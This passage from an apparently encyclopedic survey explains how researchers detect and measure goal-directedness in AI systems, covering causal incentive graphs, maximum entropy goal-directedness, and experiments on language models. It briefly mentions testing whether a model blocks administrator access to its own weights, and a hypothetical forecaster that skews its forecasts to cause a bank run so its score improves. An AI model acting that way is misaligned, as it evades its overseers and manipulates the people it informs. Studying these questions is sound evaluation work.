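The other example is the actor-critic system, which behaves as if it were trying to control the world, although it has no such incentive under the path criterion. The actor follows the critic's predictions, and the critic is optimised to match the real reward, which depends on how the action changes the state of the world. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned incentive diagrams because a reasonable-looking diagram of this system, with the critic as the only agent, implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward.

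Algorithm 1 shows what that diagram gets wrong. If the experimenter changes how actions affect the state, the critic learns different predictions, so an arrow runs from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule. There is no direct arrow to the actor's rule, because an actor given the same predictions would act the same way. But the actor's rule does respond to the critic's, so the change affects the actor indirectly. Algorithm 2 identifies two agents with different utilities, so the single-agent criterion does not apply to them.

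Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram in which one agent's action affects the state and the state affects the reward. This diagram does have a control incentive on the state. They suggested that it was an accurate but less detailed description, but gave no argument. Jørgensen and colleagues proved it by showing that every intervention on a mechanism in the coarse model corresponds to an intervention in the detailed one, and that matching interventions give the same results. In the coarse model, the actor always chooses what is best for the real reward.

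Assistants trained with human ratings can have a similar structure. The language model is trained to get a high score from a reward model, which learns to predict what raters will approve. If developers keep updating the reward model with new ratings, the pair may adapt to the raters even though the language model responds only to the score.

### Which variables to include

The test's result depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out only correctness.

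A language model's weights correspond to the blueprint. If the graph includes the weights as a variable, they are the decision, because training selects them to improve the score, and the network's output is a chance variable that depends on them. If the modeller leaves the weights out, the output becomes the decision.

In the forum discussion, Zachary Kenton, the paper's lead author, said he expected simpler sets of variables to preserve the presence or absence of agents, though perhaps not their number or which variables count as decisions. He had no results on this. The theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues supports part of his expectation, since it rules out some cases in which an agent would appear only in the coarse model. The bank example is a counterexample to another part, because its agent disappears when the score is left out and only the forecast and the event remain. Even if the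 event is made to ignore the forecast, the retrained forecast still follows the chance of a run when that changes from 0.5 to 0.25, because the forecast still affects the hidden score. The second condition, taken literally, therefore fails.

### Are the mechanism labels arbitrary?

Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised a more basic difficulty in a comment on the summary by Kenton and colleagues. The definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with that division, so the modeller has to decide what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representations of the system's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively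 right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way of identifying them.

Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but replied that the work's main value is to clarify concepts and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. This is a fair defence of the theory, but there is little hope of running the full procedure on a large language model, since every change to a training mechanism requires training another network. Researchers could run it on a case like the bank, which needs only a very small forecaster.

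In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give an example in which the algorithms' result depends on how the modeller labels a variable. A mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, moves, and either gets it or doesn't. They argue that this has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice, with the cheese's position affecting what the mouse does. The algorithms find an agent if the modeller calls the cheese's position a mechanism, but not if the modeller treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. MacDermott and Everitt also worked on *Discovering Agents*, so this is partly a correction of their own work. The 2024 paper proposes an alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which needs no mechanism variables. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept that a goal that predicts behaviour in familiar conditions may fail to predict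 it when conditions change, a drawback that interventions may fix.

Everitt's reply to Carey points to an appendix of *Discovering Agents* that derives the labels from a repeated game. A learner chooses between slot machines and sees what each choice pays. In a graph of two rounds, the first payout affects the second round's policy. Removing the first round's choice and payout leaves a direct arrow from the machines' payout rule to the policy, and merging the two rounds gives the mechanised graph. The mechanisms are whatever stays the same between rounds, so the modeller doesn't have to pick them by hand.

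This answers the objection for a mouse that faces the same ice every day, but for a language model the answer depends on what counts as a round. If a round is a complete training run followed by use, a description of the bank in the prompt is an ordinary variable, and the frozen network never adapts. If a round is one question in a long conversation about the same bank, the description persists from round to round, so it behaves like a mechanism and a model that uses it does adapt. In their Causal Incentives essay, MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending the framework with interventions at several timescales. An experimenter could then measure how fast a system adapts without first choosing a single length for a round.

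## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises a particular utility function than by supposing that it picks at random. The result is a number, whereas the test on mechanised graphs gives only a yes or a no. MEG follows Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

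### From a goal to a number

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and then moves. There is no ice this time, but the mouse goes towards the cheese only 80% of the time. The analyst first chooses the mouse's move as the decision variable and whether it gets the cheese as the target variable, then hypothesises that the mouse has a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

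A utility function doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because an agent that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make one prediction for every level of success. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. This policy has the goal and that level of competence, and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

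π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]).

Here d is an action, s is what the system observed, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best action, and at large negative values it concentrates on the worst. At moderate positive values, the policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

The analyst then looks for the β whose policy gives the highest average log probability to what the system actually did. The best β is the one that gives the same expected utility as the system. The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which corresponds to β = ln 2 and a prediction that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is

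0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess gives each direction a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best prediction would be perfect and score 0, so the mouse's MEG would be 0.69.

The general formula is

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

The maximum is over the most-random policies π′ for the utility function U, and the expectation is over the system's actual behaviour π. The sum is over all the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at D.

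MEG can be read as an amount of evidence. If a mouse moves towards its goal 80% of the time, each move multiplies the odds favouring the goal hypothesis over pure chance by about 1.2 on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 24 moves, compared with seven for a mouse that never misses.

An analyst who doesn't know the utility function can specify just the target variables and take the highest MEG over all utility functions that depend on them. For the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, because the mouse may want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care.

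### Properties

MEG is never negative. It is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and it can't exceed the sum over all decisions of the logarithm of the number of options. A policy reaches that maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. Anyone who prefers a signed measure can make the result negative for policies that do worse than random.

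Changing the zero or the unit of a utility function leaves MEG unchanged, as it should. An existing method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, lacks this property if the analyst plugs in a known utility function. If the utility is +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, the method's prediction for a mouse that never misses scores −0.13. With utilities of +2 and −2, it scores −0.018, so the same mouse looks more goal-directed. MEG avoids this by searching over β, which halves when the utilities double.

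A system also has zero MEG towards anything it can't affect. If no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy is the uniform one. A rain forecaster has zero MEG towards rain, however accurate its forecasts are. Likewise, a network in pretraining on a fixed corpus has zero MEG towards anything its predictions can't affect, including the writers and the bank.

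The fourth result applies when a set of variables S screens off the decision from a target T, meaning that anyone who knows S learns nothing more about T from the decision. In that case, MEG towards S is at least as high as MEG towards T. The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. Both functions then rank all policies identically. MacDermott and colleagues call S a pseudo-terminal goal, because behaviour alone can't show that the system wants S only as a means to T. For example, if a forecast can affect a bank run only through depositors' withdrawals, a forecaster that appears to aim at a run must appear to aim at withdrawals at least as strongly.

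### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind pushes it an extra square up with probability 0.3. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. For each policy, they computed MEG towards the true reward. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy's moves, and computed MEG towards the one it found.

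In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and tested the optimal policy each time.

| Length of goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

According to the paper, MEG falls in the first column because more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of a deliberate aim. However, MEG rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step. The fitted figures stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of just those squares predicts the policy better than the true goal does. For the one-square goal, the fitted figure is below the figure for the true reward. A perfect search over all utility functions would give a figure at least as high as the one for the true reward,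 but this kind of search can get stuck, so its results are only lower bounds.

The other experiment used policies that took a random action some of the time.

| Share of random actions | MEG, true reward | MEG, fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
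| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both columns fall towards zero, as they should, but the first starts surprisingly low. The optimal policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8, and the score drops to 2.4 when one action in ten is random. This is probably because MEG's model of an imperfect agent rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas the random actions here are as likely to lead off the cliff as into a harmless detour. Orseau and colleagues' agent hypothesis allows for this kind of random mistake. A low MEG towards a known goal can therefore mean that the system pursues the goal but makes mistakes that are unlikely under MEG's model.

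### The bank example

The calculations for the bank in the rest of this section are original to this reference. Suppose the newspaper's AI may publish only 0.16, 0.5 or 0.84. The first and last are close to the two forecasts that maximise the log score, and 0.5 is the honest one. Runs then follow 29.6%, 50% or 70.4% of the time. With the run as the target, the most-random policies choose the three forecasts with probabilities proportional to

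exp(0.296β), exp(0.5β) and exp(0.704β).

A forecaster that always announces 0.84 is perfectly predictable at a very large β, so its MEG is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible with three options. If it always announces 0.5 instead, raising β shifts probability towards 0.84 and lowering β shifts it towards 0.16. No β gives 0.5 a probability above one third, the same as a uniform guess, so the MEG is 0.

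Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 0.16 or 0.84. It exploits its influence as fully as the one that always announces 0.84, and has the same expected log score of −0.665. Yet its MEG towards the run is also 0, because it makes the outcome easier to predict without favouring either the bank's failure or its survival. Any utility function over a yes-or-no event makes expected utility linear in the event's probability, so no such function can favour both high and low probabilities over those in between.

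Using the log score as the utility function does pick this up:

| Forecaster | MEG, run as target | MEG, log score as utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 1.10 (as the worst policy) |
| Always 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.16 or 0.84 by coin toss | 0 | 0.41 |

The last two get ln 1.5 because 0.16 and 0.84 score equally well, so the best prediction splits evenly between them. The honest forecaster gets the maximum because 0.5 has the lowest expected score of the three, which makes it look as if it is trying to minimize its own score. Its result on the signed version is −1.10, but this depends on which forecasts are allowed. If the paper also allowed 0.01 and 0.99, which score much worse than 0.5, the signed result would be +0.29, even though the forecaster would still publish 0.5.

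A result of 1.10 towards the run is also weak evidence that the forecaster wants one, because a program that always publishes 0.84 would get the same result. Varying the circumstances helps to distinguish the two. Suppose that on half of all days depositors do the opposite of what they read, so that the chance of a run is 0.8 − 0.6q, and the forecaster knows which kind of day it is. A forecaster who wants the bank to fail publishes 0.84 on ordinary days and 0.16 on contrary ones, and still scores 1.10. The program that always publishes 0.84 scores 0, because a β that predicts it well on one kind of day predicts it badly on the other. This is a version of the mechanised-graph experiment in which the change in depositors' behaviour is treated as something the forecaster observes.

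### Choosing targets for a language model

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the target variables. Given a broad enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy has the maximum MEG towards its own actions. This is the triviality problem again. They conclude that measuring a language model's MEG towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

Applied to a model's text output, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) would tell us little about the model's preferences about the world, because it would measure how repetitive the text is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum MEG is ln 50,000, or about 10.8, per token, and a program that prints the same token forever reaches it. For a model that samples its text, a utility function equal to the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each text after each prompt reproduces the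 model's behaviour exactly at β = 1. MEG per token is then 10.8 minus the average entropy of the model's predictions. If that entropy is 2, a model that writes fluently scores 8.8, which is less than the program that repeats one token.

Useful targets are things outside the text that the text can affect. For the bank, they include depositors' withdrawals and the run. For a chat assistant, they might include what a reader believes after the conversation or whether the user comes back the next day. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences in some unknown direction. An analyst can test for influence in every direction at once by choosing those preferences as the target. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, suggest asking whether a language model tries to block administrator access to the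 server that holds its weights.

The theorem about means and ends helps with the choice. If MEG for withdrawals is zero, the model also has no measurable aim at a run, or at anything else that the forecast affects only through withdrawals. A high MEG for withdrawals doesn't establish an aim at any of their effects. The model affects everything else through its own text, but MEG for that text is high for almost any model, so measuring it rules nothing out.

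*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that a pretrained language model is not goal-directed because it does not act to push its environment towards a preferred state. Maximum entropy goal-directedness agrees for pretraining on a fixed corpus, where it is zero for outside variables. Once people read and act on the model's text, it has to be measured for each outside variable.

MEG also depends on whether the target includes the prompt. MacDermott and colleagues note that if a system takes instructions, the target has to include them, or the measure will miss much of the system's goal-directedness. For testing goal agnosticism, leaving the prompt out is just as useful. Suppose half the prompts ask for a column by the crank and half for one by the bank's publicist, and the model announces 0.84 for the first and 0.16 for the second. With the run alone as the target, MEG is 0.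 With the run and the prompt together, it is 1.10, because the utility function can now assign higher utility to a run under one prompt and to no run under the other. The first figure tests for an unconditional preference and the second for a conditional one, so a goal-agnostic model should score near zero on the first but could score high on the second.

### Dependence on the situations sampled

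That first figure is zero only because the prompts are evenly mixed. If nine in ten came from people who wanted the crank, the same network would have an MEG of 0.56 towards the run. An experimenter has to specify the mix of prompts before the figure can be interpreted, as with the first clause of porby's definition.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different MEG if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment.

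Knowing a system's true goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well, but the first predicts that the treatments will succeed for 20% and 80% of the new patients respectively, and the second predicts 80% and 40%. An observer who knows that the AI wants to cure people and has watched every decision still can't say which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour allows an observer to rule out a decision after such a change. Roughly, ruling one out is easier when the new condition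 was already common in the data.

MEG calculates expected utility from how the environment really works and ignores what the agent believes. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that depositors do the opposite of what they read, and so publishes 0.16 to cause a run. His MEG towards the run is 1.10, but the signed version would record him as trying to prevent it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in terms of beliefs, saying that many pairings of a goal with a model of the world fit the same behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, which include optimal behaviour and an observer who can design the environments.

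### Computational cost

For a problem with many steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last decision to find the most random policy for a given β. It then compares that policy's expected utility with the system's, and raises or lowers β until the two match. The algorithm doesn't need an explicit causal graph, but it requires running other policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. For example, if the newspaper has only printed 0.84, the records don't show what depositors would do on reading 0.5.

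The CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop because the environment is small. An exact calculation for text would be too large for that, because it would have to treat every possible passage as a separate situation. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be intractable for large problems, and they suggest approximations that would give only a rough lower bound. For a language model, the practical approach is to reduce its output to a few options, as with the three forecasts, but the results then depend on how finely the output is divided.

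In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained 50 policies on sparse reward functions and 50 on ordinary random ones in a simulated taxi game, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learned to do so, and running it on a new policy takes little computation compared with calculating MEG. However, it measures only how closely a policy resembles those trained on sparse rewards, which is narrower than what MEG measures.

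### Criticisms and extensions

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid without any cheese, where wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both cases because every policy does equally well. They object that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, since no behaviour could have scored higher. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues already say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent.

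Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and someone has to list these candidate goals before fit can be measured. In CliffWorld, a policy trained for a four-square goal fits a narrower goal better. Rajcic and Søgaard add that when two mice respond to each other, the analyst has to solve a game, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that a formal measure makes explicit both the interpretation and the candidate goals it is relative to. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Rajcic and Søgaard also say that such measures show how well a model fits a system.

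Later work has addressed two of the gaps. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates aims from ability by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random, so a weak system that fully uses its capabilities can still score 1.

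The other gap is that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions observed. Jørgensen and colleagues tested a related predictive idea under interventions, on groups instead of individuals. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, then altered the citizens' preferences. They judged whether a country counted as an agent by how well treating it as one predicted the new levels, compared with a baseline that predicted no change. When countries adopted the median vote, the agent model's error was 89% lower than the baseline's, and under a scheme that charges voters for their effect on others it was 95% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the agent model did 9% worse than the baseline.

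## Measurements of goal-directedness in language models

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) takes too much computation to measure for ordinary text, so researchers have measured goals in language models in other ways. Some give a model a small puzzle and compare its moves with the best ones available. Others ask it to choose between possible states of the world and check whether its choices are consistent. Almost all the models they test have had further training after pretraining and are following instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about models trained only to predict text.

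### Unable or not trying

If a model builds a short tower when the instructions ask for a tall one, it may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may not have bothered to measure them properly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates these explanations by testing each skill alone before testing them together. The score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result on the whole task, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R_c is the average result the model would get if it made full use of the skills it showed separately.

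The tests take place in a text-based world of toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. In the simplest task, it must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. To find R_c, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. With five blocks, two chosen at random average 15 cm together, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. With invented averages of 17 cm for the simulated builder and 16.5 cm for the model, the model would score (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

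A second task gives the model the block heights and asks it to plan two towers of nearly equal height. A third also has the model build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong and random Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt. The last task also requires the model to measure the blocks itself.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built its towers without doing so. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single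 conversation, so long contexts don't fully explain the drop.

The score measures more than task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. The score also depends on the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

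This method measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore come from a competing goal. A base model could also score low because it is accurately predicting what a careless builder would do.

### A key that opens nothing

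In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and some maze-like. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers measured accuracy by counting how many of its steps a shortest-path algorithm would also have allowed. Accuracy fell as grids got larger or had more walls.

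They then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving towards the bottom right.

The next experiments added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Optimal moves made up 97% of the total, and 75% of the others went towards the key. That 75% should be compared with about 50%, because about half of random moves in an open grid would also reduce the distance to any given square. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal a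 little less often than in identical grids without a key (71% against 76%).

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in games. Pretraining could plausibly interfere with an assigned goal in this way without the model wanting keys, because a predictor trained on descriptions of games would also expect the player to get the key.

Both experiments assigned the model a goal, but in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own. In their game, a player picks one of six potions to brew and tries to discover its recipe. The 175 human players gradually explored, and different people made different choices, although nobody paid them to learn recipes. Most of the five models either kept brewing one potion whose recipe they had already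 worked out or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. Repeating a success may reflect a preference, but a model would also do this if it were only continuing the pattern in its context.

### Asking for preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt showed two of these and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

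They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time. The better such a formula predicts the answers, the more coherent the preferences.

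Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The largest models also chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

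Later work has partly confirmed these results. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses choices between tasks instead of stated opinions and also finds that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that economic choices broadly support treating language models as agents with stable, measurable preferences. It also reports that fine-tuning can precisely set a model's risk tolerance to a chosen level, so a stable preference may be one that a developer recently trained into the model.

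The main criticism is that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy. A program that always chose the longer sentence would never produce a cycle of preferences. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore varied the outcomes. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to form a seven-step scale, and compared every step with the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should not become less likely to choose that outcome when it improves.

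A series of seven results passed only if the model's preference never fell from one step to the next. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%, which is evidence that coherence does not simply grow with scale. The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole series. It can also be too lenient, because a model that chooses the same side at every step passes even if the improvement has no effect on its choices.

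*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) also varied the stakes in six trade-offs designed for AI systems. Choices changed significantly with the intensity of the scenario in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

### From a stated choice to the world

Even perfectly coherent answers don't show whether a model would act to bring about the outcomes it chooses. In a forced-choice test, the model only outputs a letter, which has no effect on the outcomes described, such as a change in global poverty.

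Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences act as incentives. They fitted utilities for seven instruction-tuned models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave each model writing tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without being told which version had produced each.

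| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better and that the judges could tell. The harmful outcomes did make the models' work worse, which counts against the objection that they didn't believe in the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so a trained reluctance may explain the worse work without any general tendency to work for preferred outcomes.

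Language models also don't reliably act on the beliefs they state. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), six instruction-tuned models gave a probability for an event and then made a decision that depended on it. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities. Adding payoffs to the question also shifted those probabilities by more than sampling noise would explain. In the bank example, a forecaster with a preference about the bank might distort its forecast in the same way. But payoffs can also distort a model's numbers simply by confusing it, so a test has to look at the direction of the shift.

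A sharper test, original to this reference, uses the bank example. The tester takes a model that says it prefers the bank to survive and tells it whether each day is ordinary or one of the contrary days described earlier, when depositors do the opposite of what they read. An honest forecaster would give 0.5 on both kinds of day. A model that acts on its stated preference should forecast less than 0.5 on ordinary days and more than 0.5 on contrary ones. A model that optimizes only for log score would move away from 0.5 in either direction on ordinary days, but stay at 0.5 on contrary days, when 0.5 scores best.

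Stated preferences also depend heavily on the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The weights were the same each time, so whatever preferences the method measured were largely conditional on the character in the prompt. Goal agnosticism allows conditional preferences.

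### What behaviour cannot reveal

More tests of this kind would help, but even unlimited observation may not be enough to predict what a system will do in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues prove this by considering the worst case. In their example of the AI that chooses between two treatments, 40% of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the extra drug produces. The second treatment worked for all of them, and the first worked for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the drug changed their blood pressure. As far as an observer can tell, the AI may believe that the second treatment would fail for all of that 60% and the first would work for all of them, making the overall success rates 40% for the second treatment and 80% for the first. The observer therefore can't rule out that the AI will choose the first treatment.

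A treatment can be ruled out only if its best possible success rate is lower than the alternative's worst possible rate. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, this can happen only when more than half of the original patients already had the blood pressure in question. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible success rates. If the AI has information that something has changed but nobody has specified how, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

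These results assume that the AI chooses optimally, that its beliefs about the original environment are correct and that the observer knows what it is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI's real aim could be unrelated to the observed one, an observer again can't use its behaviour to narrow down what it will do after the environment changes. For a text predictor, the aim is what the tests are trying to establish, and the situations that worry people are rare in its training text. An experimenter can still learn a lot by creating those situations and observing what the model does, but extrapolating from ordinary prompts requires assumptions about how the network works.

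### Looking inside the network

Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined GPT-OSS-20B's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict specific information from these numbers. One probe reconstructed the grid, labelling each square as wall, open space, player or goal. It was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned about its move and 60% accurate afterwards. Even in the largest grids, its average error in locating the player and the goal was less than two squares.

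Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its activations. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% of the time using those from afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, although it got all five moves right only 7% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the grid and a longer plan to the immediate choice.

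The map also helps explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe decoded. This may mean that the model was heading for the goal with an imprecise idea of where it was. But two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so some wrong steps would look right on almost any inaccurate map. Replacing activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, so they have not established that the representations found by the probes cause the behaviour.

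Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that very different weights can implement the same goal, so there is no common feature for a probe to detect. Their experiment is a hard case for probes because it uses raw weights instead of activations. Sorting points into two groups is also a weak example of a goal.

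Their other objection applies more directly to the grid experiments. A mouse may learn to look for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, so its goal depends partly on its surroundings and not just on what is in its head. Similarly, finding the goal square in GPT-OSS-20B's activations with a probe doesn't show whether the model is aiming for that square or for whatever is labeled the goal in the prompt. The probe also works only because the researchers knew what to look for, and finding an aim that nobody specified would be much harder.

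### What a fair test of a base model would need

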